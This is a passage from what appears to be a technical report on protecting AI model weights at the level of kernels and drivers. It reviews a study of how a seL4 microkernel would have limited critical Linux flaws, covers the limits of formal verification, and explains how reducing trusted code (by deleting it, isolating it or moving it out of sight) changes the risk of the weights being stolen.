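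### Would a microkernel have stopped past flaws?

A microkernel is an operating system kernel that keeps only basic functions, such as passing messages between programs and keeping their memory separate. Drivers, file systems and network software run as separate processes. In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) asked how much this structure would have helped against real Linux flaws.

Three researchers took all 115 Linux CVEs with a severity score of at least 9.0 as of late 2017. For each one, they imagined an operating system with all of Linux's functions, built on the seL4 microkernel, and judged whether the flaw could still harm a security-critical application that used the network, the disk and the display. Two of them rated each flaw separately, and the third settled disagreements. Three CVEs had too little information to rate.

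| Effect of the microkernel design | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw no longer affects the application | 33 | 29% |
| The same, but only if the kernel is formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only interrupt a service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

By this assessment, 96% of the flaws would no longer have been critical. For protecting model weights, the share of flaws that could still expose secret data is more useful. In the detailed ratings, 16 of the 43 flaws in the fourth row affect confidentiality, and the other 27 affect only integrity and availability. Adding the five flaws with no improvement brings the total that could still expose secret data to 21 of 112, or 19%.

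That figure may be too low for an inference server. The hypothetical application uses graphics only for its display, so a flaw in a graphics driver could count as affecting only what appears on screen. On an inference server, the same driver handles the model's weights. If all 27 flaws could expose data there, the share would rise to 43%.

Putting a driver in its own process doesn't help if the hardware it controls can undo the separation. One of the five unimproved flaws was in a phone's touchscreen driver, which needs access to a shared internal connection. Through that connection, an attacker could replace the phone's unsigned boot software and take control before the kernel starts.

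There is good reason to doubt judgements made after the fact, because the improved system doesn't exist and nobody could attack it. The researchers also considered only Linux's flaws, but a new system would have its own, for example in the rules for which process may communicate with which. Heiser, in *seL4*, acknowledges that commercial systems built on microkernels have had critical vulnerabilities.

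The assumptions also favour the microkernel. Biggs and colleagues assume a bug-free application that encrypts what it stores and sends, and they concede that most current applications aren't designed this way. Heiser also helped develop seL4, and the raters knew which result would support it. The study is reasonable evidence that separation limits the damage from many flaws, but its percentages are informed opinions rather than measurements.

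### What a proof changes

seL4 has about 9,000 lines of code, less than 1% of the 1.5 million that a server is estimated to use from Linux. Being small would not by itself make it free of flaws. At the density Google found in Android's C and C++ code, 9,000 lines would contain about nine memory-safety flaws, and the chance of at least one would be over 99.9%. At OpenBSD's average density, the chance would be 6%.

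seL4's developers replaced this guess with a mathematical proof that the code does what its specification requires. They also proved that the kernel enforces confidentiality and integrity between programs. The proof rules out whole classes of flaw, including memory errors, so multiplying the kernel's line count by an ordinary flaw density makes no sense. A line of seL4 and a line of an ordinary driver each add one to the trusted total, but only the driver's line adds much to the expected number of flaws.

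Small code size mattered because it made the proof feasible. According to the blog post *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), the original proof took about 12 person-years, and the effort grows with the square of the code size. By that rule, NVIDIA's open driver, with 0.94 million lines, would take about 130,000 person-years. This estimate is for proofs written by people. AI models can now write proofs too, so it is a poor guide to how much work verification would take today.

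The proof assumes that the hardware works as described, and the touchscreen flaw breaks that assumption. It also covers only the kernel, not the drivers that run on top. An inference server built on seL4 would still need a GPU driver and closed GPU firmware, and both would handle the weights without such a proof.

### Three ways for a count to fall

A trusted line count can fall because somebody deleted code, isolated it or moved it out of sight. These changes have different effects on the risk of theft:

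| What happened to the code | Examples | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Unused parts of Ubuntu's kernel; display code on a server without a screen | The flaws in that code are gone |
| Isolated without access to the weights | Honeycomb's GPU driver | A thief also needs a flaw in the code that enforces the separation |
| Isolated with access to the weights | Glider's library; the Mali driver in its own process | The kernel and other programs are safer, but one flaw can still expose the weights |
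| Moved out of sight | GPUReplay's full GPU software; driver code that NVIDIA moved into GSP firmware | The flaws remain, and the risk depends on who can reach the new location |

An operator can reduce the amount of trusted code without the vendor's help by building a smaller kernel or leaving NVIDIA's display modules unloaded. Isolating NVIDIA's driver from the weights would be much harder, because outsiders can't examine the firmware that carries out the driver's commands. When a vendor announces a smaller driver, the owner of the weights should ask where the missing code now runs and whether that code can still read the weights.
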